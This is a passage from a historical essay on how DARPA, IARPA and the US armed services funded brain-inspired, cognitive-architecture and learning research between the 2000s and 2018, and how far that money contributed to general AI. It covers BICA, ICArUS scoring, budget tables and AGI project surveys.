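BICA's participants were more upset about losing DARPA's funding than about losing any particular design. O'Reilly continued to study vision and navigation with Navy funding, but he and Mark Gluck of Rutgers thought that only DARPA would pay for an attempt to model the whole brain.

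### Brain-like chips and physical intelligence

DARPA returned to brain-inspired computing in 2008, this time through hardware. An ordinary computer moves data between its memory and its processor, which takes time and energy. DARPA's SyNAPSE programme paid engineers to design chips that worked more like nerve tissue, with many simple units and memory stored in the connections between them. IBM received $4.9 million for the first phase, as Bai (2008) reported in *IBM to Build "Thinking" Computers Modeled on the Brain*. In 2014, the company unveiled a chip with a million artificial neurons.

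SyNAPSE was general only in the sense that its chips resembled the brain, which is a general-purpose organ. A brain-like chip can still run narrow AI, such as a system that recognises cars in a video, though it uses less electricity than a conventional chip would.

Physical Intelligence, which DARPA was promoting by 2009, was more speculative. Its premise was that intelligence is a physical process, so a suitable electronic or chemical system might develop intelligent behaviour without anyone programming it. "General" here described the theory, which was supposed to apply to brains and machines alike, rather than the number of tasks a machine would perform. The programme reminded some readers of a neuroscience blog of BICA, which two anonymous commenters remembered as a contest between large egos over money (Neurocritic, 2009). Their comments are weak evidence, but there was probably some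 friction, since eight teams were competing for a far larger second contract.

### The learning programmes

Most of DARPA's other work on general abilities concerned learning. The Transfer Learning programme came closest to the usual definition of general AI, because it dealt with tasks for which nobody had prepared the system. DARPA wanted software that could perform well the first time it met a new situation, by reusing what it had learned elsewhere. A tester can measure this by counting how much practice the earlier learning saves. Suppose a program needs 100 practice rounds to master a new game, and an identical program that has already learned a different game needs 60. The earlier learning has saved 40 rounds.

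DARPA planned to make such tests gradually harder. A system would first face unknown tasks within a familiar subject, and later problems that required knowledge from several subjects. Some of the programme's most lasting results were statistical. Daphne Koller, then a young professor at Stanford, credits the programme with supporting methods that label many related things at once, such as all the words in a sentence. Researchers used these methods widely, but in narrow systems.

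DARPA's Integrated Learning programme aimed to build software that could learn a complicated procedure from a single example. If the software watched officers plan a day's flights, it would combine what it saw with stored facts about aircraft and reasoning about how to keep planes apart. BBN won $5.5 million for the first phase, and the work could have been worth $24 million over four years, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA awards artificial intelligence work* (2006). The software would use many kinds of reasoning, but DARPA intended it for only a few jobs, mainly military planning and medical supplies.

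Bootstrapped Learning was broader. People would teach the computer much as they teach one another, so in principle it could learn any subject that someone was willing to teach it. The hope behind Siri's original design was similar. Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007) reported that SRI received $10 million to lead a 15-month first phase. Dan Oblinger, who managed the programme, called the programme a completely new approach to machine learning.

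Machine Reading followed in November 2008, when DARPA issued the solicitation *BAA 09-03 Machine Reading*. Programs that reason need facts in a formal language, and writing those facts by hand is slow. DARPA wanted software that could extract them from ordinary text. IBM won $23.7 million to develop a prototype and BBN won $29.7 million, according to Defense Industry Daily. A system that could read about anything would be general in its range of subjects, but this software had to succeed at a set task that required reading. The goal was not to capture everything in a text in a general-purpose form, according to *Machine Reading* by UTCS Artificial Intelligence, the University of Texas group involved.

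In several of these programmes, DARPA asked for a general ability but measured it on particular tasks, because it needed scores to decide which teams to keep funding. The teams therefore worked on those tasks. This was probably unavoidable, and it helps explain why ambitious solicitations so often led to useful narrow software.

The Deep Learning programme, which began in 2009, turned out to be the most relevant to later AI. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of artificial neurons. In older systems, engineers chose by hand which features of an image mattered, such as edges or corners, whereas a deep network learns them from examples. Alspector and Dietterich describe one that learned to detect edges in its first layer and parts of faces in higher layers. The method was general, because engineers could use much the same technique on pictures, speech or text, but each network they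 trained still did one job.

DARPA classed the programme as basic research. Its results attracted wide attention only after a deep network won an important image-recognition contest in 2012. An observer in 2009 who had read only the solicitations would probably have picked BICA or Bootstrapped Learning as the more serious step towards general AI.

### The narrow work and the money

DARPA also funded a lot of narrow AI in the same years. In 2002 it started a programme to find terrorist networks by predicting missing links between people, places and organisations. It offered prizes for driverless cars, and in 2005 Stanford's car won a 132-mile race across the desert. In fiscal year 2006 it spent $11.9 million on robots that could learn to walk or drive over rough ground, more than it spent on all of BICA's designs.

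Weapons could cost far more. The next phase of an armed robot helicopter project would have cost $160 million, according to *Darpa losing control of killer drones* (2005). DARPA cancelled the project when the Army lost interest. Since the agency also abandoned narrow projects with an obvious military use, the end of BICA is poor evidence that it had turned against general AI.

The budget is better evidence. In February 2005 DARPA expected its spending on cognitive computing to double within six years. The table compares that plan with later figures, including those in DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) and its 2011 successor.

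| Fiscal year | Planned in February 2005 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $149.8 million | $145.8 million |
| 2006 | $200.8 million | $163.4 million |
| 2009 | $274.2 million | $122.8 million |
| 2010 | $301.2 million | $132.6 million |
| 2011 | $309.2 million | $90.1 million, plus $44.7 million on a new line |

The sharp drop in 2011 mostly reflects an accounting change. DARPA created a separate budget line called *Machine Intelligence* and moved Machine Reading into it, according to its 2011 budget for that line. Together the two lines came to $134.8 million, slightly more than the year before. But the growth DARPA had planned never happened, and the combined sum was less than half the 2005 forecast.

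Even these figures include work that was not on general systems, because DARPA used the word "cognitive" loosely. The 2006 total included $12.6 million for computer networks that could repair themselves after an attack, and $8.2 million for helping soldiers absorb information under stress. A generous count of the general work would include PAL and the special hardware, as well as the heading that contained BICA and Transfer Learning. That comes to $86.6 million, or about 3 per cent of DARPA's $3 billion budget at the time.

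### A new direction or a recurring interest

Brachman, Gunning and Burke describe the 2000s as DARPA's third attempt to build integrated systems. By their account, the agency first tried in the 1960s with a robot called Shakey, then returned to working on separate problems when that proved too hard. It did the same after a second attempt in the 1980s. They see this as persistence, because DARPA kept returning to an idea that specialists would have neglected if left to themselves.

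They ran some of the programmes, so they know the history well and have a reason to present it favourably. The timeline in their article includes PAL and the driverless car races but not BICA, which Gunning managed. They also treat integration as the route to general intelligence, but an integrated system can still be narrow. Stanford's car combined sensors, maps, learning and steering in one system, yet it could only drive. DARPA's interest looks almost continuous if integrated systems count as general AI, but if a system must be able to take on tasks that nobody built it for, only BICA, Transfer Learning, Bootstrapped Learning and parts of PAL qualify.

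On either reading, one DARPA office changed its research agenda in 2002, and the change lasted only while that office could defend it. Within a few years DARPA was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on PAL, an assistant that was supposed to learn almost any office job. But it abandoned BICA, its most general programme, after the design phase, when continuing would have cost less than a third of what it wanted for PAL. The case that DARPA had committed itself to general AI would be much stronger if it had built BICA's systems and spent anything like the $309 million it once planned for 2011.

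## Did the intelligence agencies and armed services follow?

DARPA abandoned BICA in 2007, the year the intelligence agencies got their own research agency, IARPA. In December 2010, IARPA began paying teams to model how several parts of the brain work together. Some of BICA's scientists may have moved to the new programme along with the idea. HRL Laboratories, a company that led one of the IARPA teams, lists two people who worked on BICA, Randall O'Reilly and George Mason University's Giorgio Ascoli, among its research partners in *Center for Human Machine Collaboration (CHMC)*.

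The armed services also paid for research on machines that could reason, though the Navy had started long before DARPA changed direction in 2002. None of these sponsors ran a programme to build general AI, but some asked for abilities that a general AI would need, usually because they wanted to understand people better or to reduce the number of people they needed.

### IARPA and the analyst's problem

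Intelligence analysts often have to explain events from reports that are few, unreliable and ambiguous. If satellite photographs show lorries visiting a disused factory at night, an analyst has to think of possible explanations, such as smuggling or a secret weapons workshop, judge how well each one fits the photographs, and decide what to look for next. IARPA called this sensemaking. *ICArUS*, the agency's summary of the programme, defines it as detecting patterns in data and inferring their causes, even when the data are sparse and noisy.

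IARPA wanted a model of sensemaking that could predict where analysts would go wrong, so that the agency could improve their methods. It also hoped the model would prepare the way for automated tools with the strengths of a human analyst. It was more cautious about this second use when it asked for proposals in 2010, writing in *Integrated Cognitive-Neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS) Program* that the models "may serve to help define a platform" for such tools.

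Psychologists already had a theory of sensemaking. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2013) summarises it. People understand events through a "frame", such as a story or a map, which determines what counts as relevant data. New facts may add detail to the frame, cast doubt on it or force people to replace it. An analyst who thinks the factory is a smugglers' depot will care about the time of the deliveries, but a photograph of a new ventilation system might suggest that it is a workshop. The theory describes this process well but can't predict how confident an analyst will be after the fourth report, and IARPA wanted a model that could.

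IARPA also wanted the model to work like a brain. Each team had to represent seven brain systems, including the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control attention, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. A panel of neuroscientists checked that each model's parts and connections were consistent with what researchers knew about real brains. IARPA ruled out programs that produced the right answers by methods unlike the brain's. It reasoned that biases come from the brain's design and limited resources, so a brain-like model should predict human mistakes across a wider range of tasks.

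MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the government, designed the tests. It published them in several reports, all titled *Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)*, starting with an overview by Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues (2014). The main requirements were as follows.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2010 to December 2012 | January 2013 to June 2014 |
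| Teams | HRL, BBN, Lockheed Martin | HRL, BBN |
| Main problem | Work out who carried out an attack | Defend sites against an opponent who may change tactics |
| People in the final experiment | 103 | 123 |
| Brain systems that had to pass review | 3 | 5 |
| Required match to people's answers | 50% | 65%, on a different scale |
| Biases the model had to reproduce | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 |

BBN's contract was worth $3 million, according to The Register's *CIA's DARPA working on human-brain-mimicking tech*. The company hoped the research would eventually help agencies find useful intelligence in huge files of surveillance video. IARPA had expected a five-year programme with three phases, but it asked for proposals for only the first two, and the programme ended after those.

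### The map tasks

In phase 1, people and models looked at a simulated map and estimated which of several groups was behind an attack. MITRE gave the groups neutral names, such as Aqua and Bromine, so that nobody could use what they knew about real insurgents. In the first three tasks, attacks appeared on the map one after another, and players had to learn where each group usually struck and how often. In the other three, players received several kinds of intelligence and a handbook of rules for interpreting them.

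A companion report of the same title by Burns, Greenwald and Fine (2014) gives the rules. An attack near a government building is four times as likely to come from group A or B as from C or D. An attack in dense traffic is four times as likely to come from A or C as from B or D. Suppose an attack happens near a government building in dense traffic, and all four groups seemed equally likely beforehand. The correct answer takes three steps:

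1. On the building alone, the probabilities for A, B, C and D are 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent.
2. On the traffic alone, they are 40, 10, 40 and 10 per cent.
3. Multiplying the two figures for each group and rescaling the results to add up to 100 gives 64, 16, 16 and 4 per cent.

MITRE found that most people tended to average the two sets of figures rather than multiply them. Averaging here gives 40, 25, 25 and 10 per cent. Group A is still the leading suspect, but the player is much less sure of it than the evidence justifies.

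Phase 2 was a game between a human defender, Blue, and a computer attacker, Red. In the specification (Burns, 2014), Blue received reports about a site and then chose whether to stay or move away. If the site is worth 4 points and Blue would win only a quarter of the fights there, Blue loses 2 points on average by staying when Red attacks. Blue loses 1 point by moving away when Red does not attack. Moving is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above one in three.

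To estimate that chance, Blue had to combine what it knew about Red's habits and strength with intercepted signals. The interception system reported "yes" before 60 per cent of attacks, but also on 20 per cent of days without an attack. If the chance of an attack was 50 per cent beforehand, a "yes" should raise it to 75 per cent. In trials, people tended to answer 60 per cent, the figure they had just read. In some rounds Red also switched between passive and aggressive styles, and Blue had to notice the change.

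### Scoring a model against people

IARPA scored the models on how closely they matched the average person. In phase 1, MITRE compared the probabilities that people gave (P) with those from the model (M), using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

K = Σ P × log₂(P / M)

K is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. MITRE converted it into a similarity score, S = 100% × 2^(−K), and then asked how much better the model did than a program that gave every group an equal chance:

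score = (S_model − S_equal) / (100% − S_equal)

If the model's answers were 80 per cent similar to people's and the equal-chances answer was 60 per cent similar, the model scored 20/40, or 50 per cent, just enough to pass.

MITRE changed the measure in phase 2 because people's answers were often so close to 50–50 that no model could do much better than a program that always answered 50 per cent. Part of the new score depended only on the gap between the model's probabilities and people's, which made the higher pass mark less demanding than it looks. If people put the chance of an attack at 60 per cent, a program that always answered 50 per cent would score 80 per cent on that part, above the required 65. Burns acknowledged that scores could be high when people's answers were nearly random, and MITRE planned to also calculate the old measure for comparison.

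The models also had to reproduce people's biases. MITRE measured overconfidence and underconfidence by scoring the certainty of each set of probabilities from 0 per cent (all groups equally likely) to 100 per cent (no doubt). In the government building example, the correct answer scores 28 per cent and the averaged answer scores 7 per cent. A model got credit for showing the bias if its answer was also less certain than the correct one.

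This method sometimes gave odd results, as in the test for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. In the last task of phase 1, players could choose which group's communications to monitor, and in early trials they chose their leading suspect about three-quarters of the time. But Burns and colleagues found that this was the best strategy. They kept the test anyway because IARPA's solicitation required one for confirmation bias, so a perfectly rational model would have passed as biased.

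### How the models performed

Lebiere and his colleagues built the best-documented phase 1 model in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture from Carnegie Mellon University. ACT-R stores facts and experiences as small units of memory. Each unit has an activation level that depends on how recently and often the program has used it, how well it fits the current situation, and random noise. To make an estimate, ACT-R can combine many similar past cases into one compromise value, giving more weight to those with high activation.

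This procedure made the model too cautious. A compromise between past cases tends to fall near the middle of their range, so the estimate moves less than the new evidence warrants. The model also raised only the figures for the groups that a clue supported and left the display to rescale the rest, which took less effort. The strongest point in the model's favour is that its designers did not have to program in most of the biases one at a time.

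The model scored more than 70 per cent overall for how closely it matched the answers of 45 MITRE employees, against a pass mark of 50. In the task that combined all the kinds of intelligence, it correctly predicted whether people would be too certain or not certain enough in 39 of 40 cases. Lebiere and his colleagues then tested the unchanged model against answers from 103 new participants at Penn State University, most of whom had taken courses in geospatial intelligence and so were probably better at the work. The overall match improved, although the model was worse at predicting how the participants' probability estimates varied from one trial to the next.

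MITRE's closing report (Burns, 2014) is less encouraging about the programme as a whole. MITRE had written its own model from a few simple equations, such as averaging two sets of probabilities instead of multiplying them. Burns found that this model predicted people's answers and biases about as well as the best brain-based models. He worked for MITRE, which had designed both the tests and the simple model, but the result is plausible because people mostly did average the probabilities.

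Modelling the brain may still have been useful. IARPA expected brain-like models to help most on unfamiliar tasks, where nobody would know in advance which simple equation to use, but the tests did not vary enough to check this. A better test would have given both kinds of model, unchanged, a very different problem, such as spotting fraud in bank records.

MITRE also tested whether more than a dozen characteristics, including years of experience as an analyst and training in statistics, could predict who would do well. None of them explained much of the variation in performance, so the research would have given agencies little help in choosing recruits.

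### An analyst's work with the hardest parts removed

Sensemaking is a very general ability. To design the tests, MITRE collected 26 cases of people making sense of maps, including the hunt for Osama bin Laden, mortgage fraud, and cholera in nineteenth-century London. IARPA gave the models a much narrower problem. It excluded language, vision and most background knowledge because researchers did not know how to build these into a brain-based model.

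Burns divides sensemaking into eight steps, and the test software carried out four of them for the player. It selected the evidence, listed the possible explanations and supplied the probabilities that connected the two. Burns thought that coming up with explanations and judging how well the evidence fitted them were arguably the most important steps. In the cholera case, the doctor John Snow had to suspect the water supply before he could test the idea against a map of deaths. The ICArUS models did not have to generate an explanation in this way.

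The scoring also suggests that IARPA cared more about understanding analysts than about replacing them. MITRE worked out the correct answers to most of the problems, but used them to identify people's mistakes, which the models then had to reproduce. An agency that mainly wanted an automated analyst would have rewarded correct answers. Burns thought the most promising product for intelligence agencies was his eight-step description of sensemaking, which instructors could use to teach human analysts to weigh evidence properly.

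IARPA came closer to asking for better AI in its next large brain project, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), which began in 2016. Its teams mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex to find out how the brain learns and use the same principles in software. The map, published in 2025, covers about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. It is a major achievement in neuroscience, but MICrONS is much better known for the map than for any new learning algorithm.

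### The Air Force and "artificial general intelligence"

In 2014, the Air Force's basic research office issued the announcement that mentioned "artificial general intelligence", under its Mathematical and Computational Cognition programme. According to Revesz, researchers who wanted to connect artificial general intelligence with cognitive modelling had to make their models more capable and show that the models explained specific experimental results.

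This combined the engineering aim of building a program that solves more problems with the psychological aim of explaining how people think. These aims usually lead to different work, because an engineer has little reason to make a program forget things as people do, while a psychologist studying forgetting may need only a program that remembers lists of words. The Air Force was willing to fund an attempt at both, so it went further towards general AI than ICArUS, in which a more capable model could score lower.

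Knowing when the Air Force began using the phrase would help explain why it did. Revesz quotes only the 2014 announcement, which shows that the phrase was in use by then but not when it was adopted. The Air Force's use of it is unlikely to go back much further than the mid-2000s, when Goertzel and Pennachin's book helped establish the term. If the Air Force adopted it around 2006, it may have been following DARPA's work on cognitive architectures. If it did so after 2012, excitement over deep learning is a more likely explanation.

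Another programme in the same directorate aimed for systems that could make robust decisions together with people. They would communicate naturally enough to earn a person's trust, condense large amounts of sensor data into useful concepts, and make quick, adaptable plans. Such systems would be valuable in almost any headquarters. But this was a distant goal, and the projects the office funded were much more specific. One, at MIT, was developing a "calculus of risk" that would keep autonomous systems within a set level of danger. Another, at Columbia University, was meant to produce a brain-inspired machine, but it studied how insects control their flight and aimed to help design tiny aircraft.

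A grant to Warren Powell of Princeton University had a more general aim, a single tool for sequential decision problems. These are problems in which each choice affects the choices available later. An air base with five spare engines, for example, has to decide each morning how many to send to other bases. If it sends four today and two of its own aircraft break down tomorrow, one of them will stay on the ground. Mathematicians describe such a problem by listing:

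- the current state, such as the number of engines in stock
- the possible decisions
- the new information that arrives after each decision, such as a breakdown
- the rule for working out the next state from the first three
- the cost or benefit to add up over time

Fuel deliveries, hospital beds and investments all fit this pattern, so one good method could serve many users. But someone has to write the list first. If the base commander starts to suspect that a supplier is selling faulty engines, the tool can't add that possibility by itself. The tool would work on a large family of mathematical problems, but a general AI would also have to recognise which problem it was facing.

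### The Navy's cognitive architectures

The Office of Naval Research had been funding models of the mind for decades by this time. It was one of the main long-term sponsors of John Anderson's work on ACT-R and also supported Soar, an architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s. Newell hoped that Soar would become a "unified theory of cognition", one set of mechanisms to explain everything from solving puzzles to learning a language. This amounted to an ambition for general intelligence, about twenty years before DARPA's cognitive systems effort.

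Soar runs in a repeated cycle. It compares its current situation with a large set of if-then rules, uses the rules that apply to suggest possible actions, and chooses one. If it can't choose, it treats the choice as a new problem, works out a solution, and stores that as a new rule so that it won't get stuck in the same place again. In principle the cycle is the same whether the program is playing chess or flying an aircraft.

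The armed forces used Soar mostly as a simulated pilot. In a large computer exercise in 1997, a version called TacAir-Soar flew hundreds of missions for the American side, so the organisers did not need a person to control every aircraft. Its designers had given it several thousand rules about tactics, radio messages and formation flying. Soar's architecture could have served many other purposes, but programmers would have had to write thousands more rules for a TacAir-Soar pilot to do a supply officer's job.

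The Navy also had practical uses for models that made human mistakes. If a program reads a radar display at about the same speed as a sailor and forgets the same things, designers can test a new display on the program before building it. Instructors can use a similar model to work out which step a student has misunderstood. Both uses need a model with a wide range of human abilities and weaknesses, so the Navy had good reason to pay for a theory of the whole mind even if it never wanted a program to do an officer's job.

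### The policy papers of 2010 to 2012

Senior officials took more interest in autonomy than in cognitive architectures. In his 2010 report *Technology Horizons*, Werner Dahm proposed highly adaptable systems that the Air Force could give more or less freedom as the situation required. Adaptability is part of generality, since an adaptable system can handle events its designers did not foresee, but adjusting a system's freedom only changes how closely people supervise it.

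In April 2011 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, named seven research priorities for the budgets of 2013 to 2017. General AI was not among them. One priority was autonomy, meaning systems that could carry out complex tasks safely and reliably in any environment. This called for breadth, but mostly in the conditions a machine could handle, so a lorry that drove itself through deserts, snow and crowded streets would meet it very well even if it could do nothing else. Another priority, "data to decisions", was to reduce the time and the number of people needed to analyse large collections of data. A general AI would be excellent for this, but so would a good video classifier, which was much closer to being available.

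The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, published its own study of autonomy in July 2012. It treated autonomy as a system's ability to govern itself within limits set by its programmers. The board reasoned that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people always decide its purpose and limits. It therefore advised the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by their level of autonomy and to ask which decisions a computer should make, which a person should make, and how the two would work together. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons four months later.

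Most of what the board recommended would let machines work with less supervision, without widening the range of tasks they could do. For example, better software might let one navy operator look after ten mine-hunting drones instead of one, but the drones would still only hunt for mines. The board did call for research on perception, planning, learning and understanding language, and a single system that was good at all of these would be a long way towards general AI. But it wanted this research mainly to make unmanned vehicles and decision aids more useful to the people in charge of them.

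## How much did defence money matter to general AI?

Agencies that never tried to build a general AI may still have helped others towards one. Their contribution depends on their share of the field's funding and on which of their ideas survived. If officials at the time believed that a large programme would produce general AI and still spent very little, they probably did not want it much. Small budgets are weaker evidence of this if officials thought no amount of money could produce it yet.

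### Military links among AGI projects

The first attempt to count every project was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Seth Baum, the institute's director, published in November 2017. Baum searched technical surveys, the field's journal, conference papers and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search for the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, adding suggestions from readers, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 72 projects.

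A project qualified if its team claimed to be working towards AGI or was trying to build something equivalent, such as human-level AI. It also had to show some activity in the previous three years, even if only a new page on its website. Any military funding or collaboration counted as a military connection, including for work unrelated to AGI. A project was recorded as having no connection only if its team said so.

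Under these rules, nine of the 72 projects had military connections and two had none. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not tell whether the other 61 did.

Seven of the nine projects were American, and most of those had grants for basic research from agencies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, including Soar, ACT-R and Leabra, the brain model of BICA's Randall O'Reilly. Two had more practical military uses. Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of common-sense facts, had helped US defence agencies analyse terrorism, and a company that grew out of Soar advertised military products. The other two projects belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

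The 2017 survey had also included a project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. Of the projects in either survey, this was the closest to a military building AGI for itself. It seems to have stopped when its leader left, which suggests that it was never a national priority.

The four largest general AI projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two European brain simulations, and none had an identifiable military connection. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from public information that no armed force was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

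A secret programme would not appear in such a survey, and the search was mainly in English. The researchers guessed that they had missed about six projects in 2020, because six that were active in 2017 had no public presence until later. That is a reasonable guess for start-ups, which eventually want customers, but it is little help in estimating the number of classified laboratories, which may never become publicly known.

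A more serious gap is that the surveys left out deep learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. Deep learning produced today's general-purpose models, but the surveys would not have counted a Pentagon grant to one of the excluded groups for a better way to train neural networks. The surveys are therefore good evidence that few self-declared AGI projects depended on armed forces, but much weaker evidence about how far defence money contributed to general AI.

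### Three totals for the same budget

Tracking spending directly is harder than counting projects. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) tried to do it in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They searched the descriptions in the Pentagon's research budget for a long list of AI terms, from "image processing" to "strong artificial intelligence", and a separate list of autonomy terms.

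The budget is divided into large "programme elements", which contain projects, which in turn contain components. Counting only the components that mention AI misses work that the agencies did not budget for separately, while counting whole programme elements includes a lot of unrelated research. The researchers did both, and also calculated a maximum by adding the AI work they found inside other programme elements. These were the results for AI research in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, in billions of dollars:

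| | Components | Whole programme elements | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Navy | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Air Force | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| DARPA | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Total | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

The first two totals match only by coincidence. Counting whole programme elements instead of components nearly doubles DARPA's figure and cuts the Navy's by more than 40%.

In one such error, the totals for basic AI research included all $1.15 billion that an Air Force programme planned to spend from 2018 to 2024, because its description listed AI among worthwhile subjects, alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks. None of the programme's six components mentioned AI. Konaev and colleagues concluded that the Pentagon was probably spending much less on basic AI research than the totals implied.

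AI and autonomy are also hard to separate. Of the 287 components that matched the AI list, 198 (69 per cent) matched the autonomy list too. But 591 of the 789 autonomy components (75 per cent) did not match the AI list, partly because the autonomy terms included broad words such as "algorithm" and "automatic". Adding the two budgets together would therefore count most of the AI work twice, and using the autonomy budget as a measure of AI spending would mostly count other work.

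The Pentagon's own figures avoid some of these problems but depend on what officials choose to call AI. The Pentagon requested $800 million for AI for fiscal year 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024 (the later figure is from Widder, Gururaja and Suchman's *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, 2024). Some of the increase may be relabelling, since managers have good reason to mention even a small AI component when AI is popular. Even a perfect total would not show how much went towards general AI, because it would include both software that recognises tanks and software that learns common sense.

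### What researchers thought money could buy

In March 2009, 21 people at AGI-09, a research conference, answered a detailed questionnaire about the future of general AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described the results. Ben Goertzel's company had failed to get money from BICA, and Seth Baum later ran the project surveys.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a survey that asked how much sooner machines would reach various milestones if the field received $100 billion a year, more than 30 times DARPA's whole budget at the time. Most respondents expected little benefit, and their predictions changed by only a few years. The exact size of the effect is hard to interpret because a typing error may have led some of them to imagine $1 billion instead.

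Their reasons were more informative than the dates. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some feared that very large grants would turn researchers into administrators, or would go to the wrong projects and squeeze out dissenting views. Several preferred giving modest grants to many different groups over a "Manhattan Project" built around one approach, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning.

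Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere because the respondents would have benefited from more money. This argument is only partly convincing, since many respondents worked on small, unfashionable projects and could expect a giant programme to fund other people's work instead.

Their advice looks worse in hindsight, because companies later put enormous sums into one approach, deep learning, and it worked far better than scattered small grants had. But $100 billion in 2009 might have gone mostly to cognitive architectures. Although researchers already had the basic method for training deep networks and could buy suitable chips, very few people thought that much larger networks would lead to general AI.

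The respondents' median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2040, meaning that it could hold a conversation well enough to seem human. As AI Impacts points out, people who attend an AGI conference are likely to be more optimistic than most. Even a DARPA manager as optimistic as they were had no reason to expect general AI from a five-year programme. The small budgets of the time are therefore weak evidence that the government did not want general AI.

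Respondents to the questionnaire also estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from the US military, a private company or an open-source project. They were not asked how likely a military developer was. Four respondents put the chance of a bad outcome above 60 per cent whoever built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, and the rest disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

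### The ideas that survived

Defence money helped to produce the methods behind today's general models, mostly through research with limited aims. The Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s that learned from examples. It also helped to fund the work on backpropagation that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. This method, which developers still use to train the largest models, compares a network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection slightly.

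From the late 1970s, the Air Force also supported early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. AI companies now use this method to improve their models' answers and reasoning.

DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks in 1987 and started a two-year programme in 1988, which it extended to eight years. The tests covered speech, sonar signals and target recognition. Alspector and Dietterich trace many of today's standard machine learning methods to this period.

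However, the government did not fund neural networks steadily. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that discouraged research in the field, and federal funding dried up for about 15 years. Researchers who depend on a few large sponsors can lose almost all their funding when those sponsors change their minds, and some of the AGI-09 respondents feared something similar.

Other funders deserve much of the credit. The deep network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 came from Hinton's group in Toronto. Hinton had moved to Canada in the 1980s partly because he did not want to take Pentagon money. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, gave about $2 million to a deep learning project led by Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017. The chips used for training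 came from a company that made them for video games, and the training text came from the web.

Several groups arrived at versions of backpropagation at about the same time, so somebody would probably have developed it without the Navy's help. Defence money may have brought the method forward by a few years, but general AI probably did not depend on the money.

Most of DARPA's more ambitious designs have left little trace in today's models. Developers now train one very large network on text, images and other data, instead of writing thousands of if-then rules, as Soar's programmers did, or building separate stores for what an agent believes and what its boss wants, as the George Mason team proposed for BICA. The network develops many of the same abilities without a separate part for each. Separate parts have returned to some extent in AI agents, which give a model extra tools for memory and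 planning. Some of their designers have deliberately borrowed from Soar and similar systems.

Other defence-funded methods spread widely without leading to general AI. DARPA's search for terrorist networks after 2001 produced ways of combining probability with logic. Researchers used them to build databases of facts from web pages, including one at Carnegie Mellon called the Never Ending Language Learner. A modern language model can answer questions about a similar range of subjects, but it gets most of its knowledge from being trained to predict the next word in ordinary text.

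The programmes that sounded most like general AI contributed less to it than some modest research on learning. Alspector and Dietterich wrote their history with DARPA's help, so they are more likely to exaggerate the agency's influence than to understate it. Yet most of the successes they describe came from modest research.

### AI Next and the companies

DARPA tried again in September 2018 with *AI Next*, a campaign of more than $2 billion across some 50 new and existing programmes. The agency divided the history of AI into waves, the first based on hand-written rules and the second on learning from data. It complained that second-wave systems needed large amounts of good data, could not adapt to changing conditions and could not explain their results. It called for a third wave of machines that would adapt to new situations (DARPA, 2018).

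Two programmes from this period had aims similar to BICA's. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, and Lifelong Learning Machines was meant to address this. DARPA wanted systems that would keep learning while in use. Machine Common Sense was meant to give computers the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that a dropped cup will fall. David Gunning, who had managed BICA, first ran Machine Common Sense. Some of his teams modelled what babies understand in their first 18 months, and others built systems that learned from the web and answered common-sense questions.

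These were serious attempts to improve generality, but they were a small part of AI Next, which also covered security, energy use and the automation of office work such as vetting people for security clearances. The answer to much of the common-sense problem then came from the second wave, as companies made language models far larger and trained them on far more text. The models became good at the kinds of questions DARPA had in mind. DARPA contributed partly by supporting a way to measure progress. Its Machine Common Sense programme helped to pay for WinoGrande, a large set of questions about what an ambiguous sentence refers to, and OpenAI reported GPT-4's score on it in 2023.

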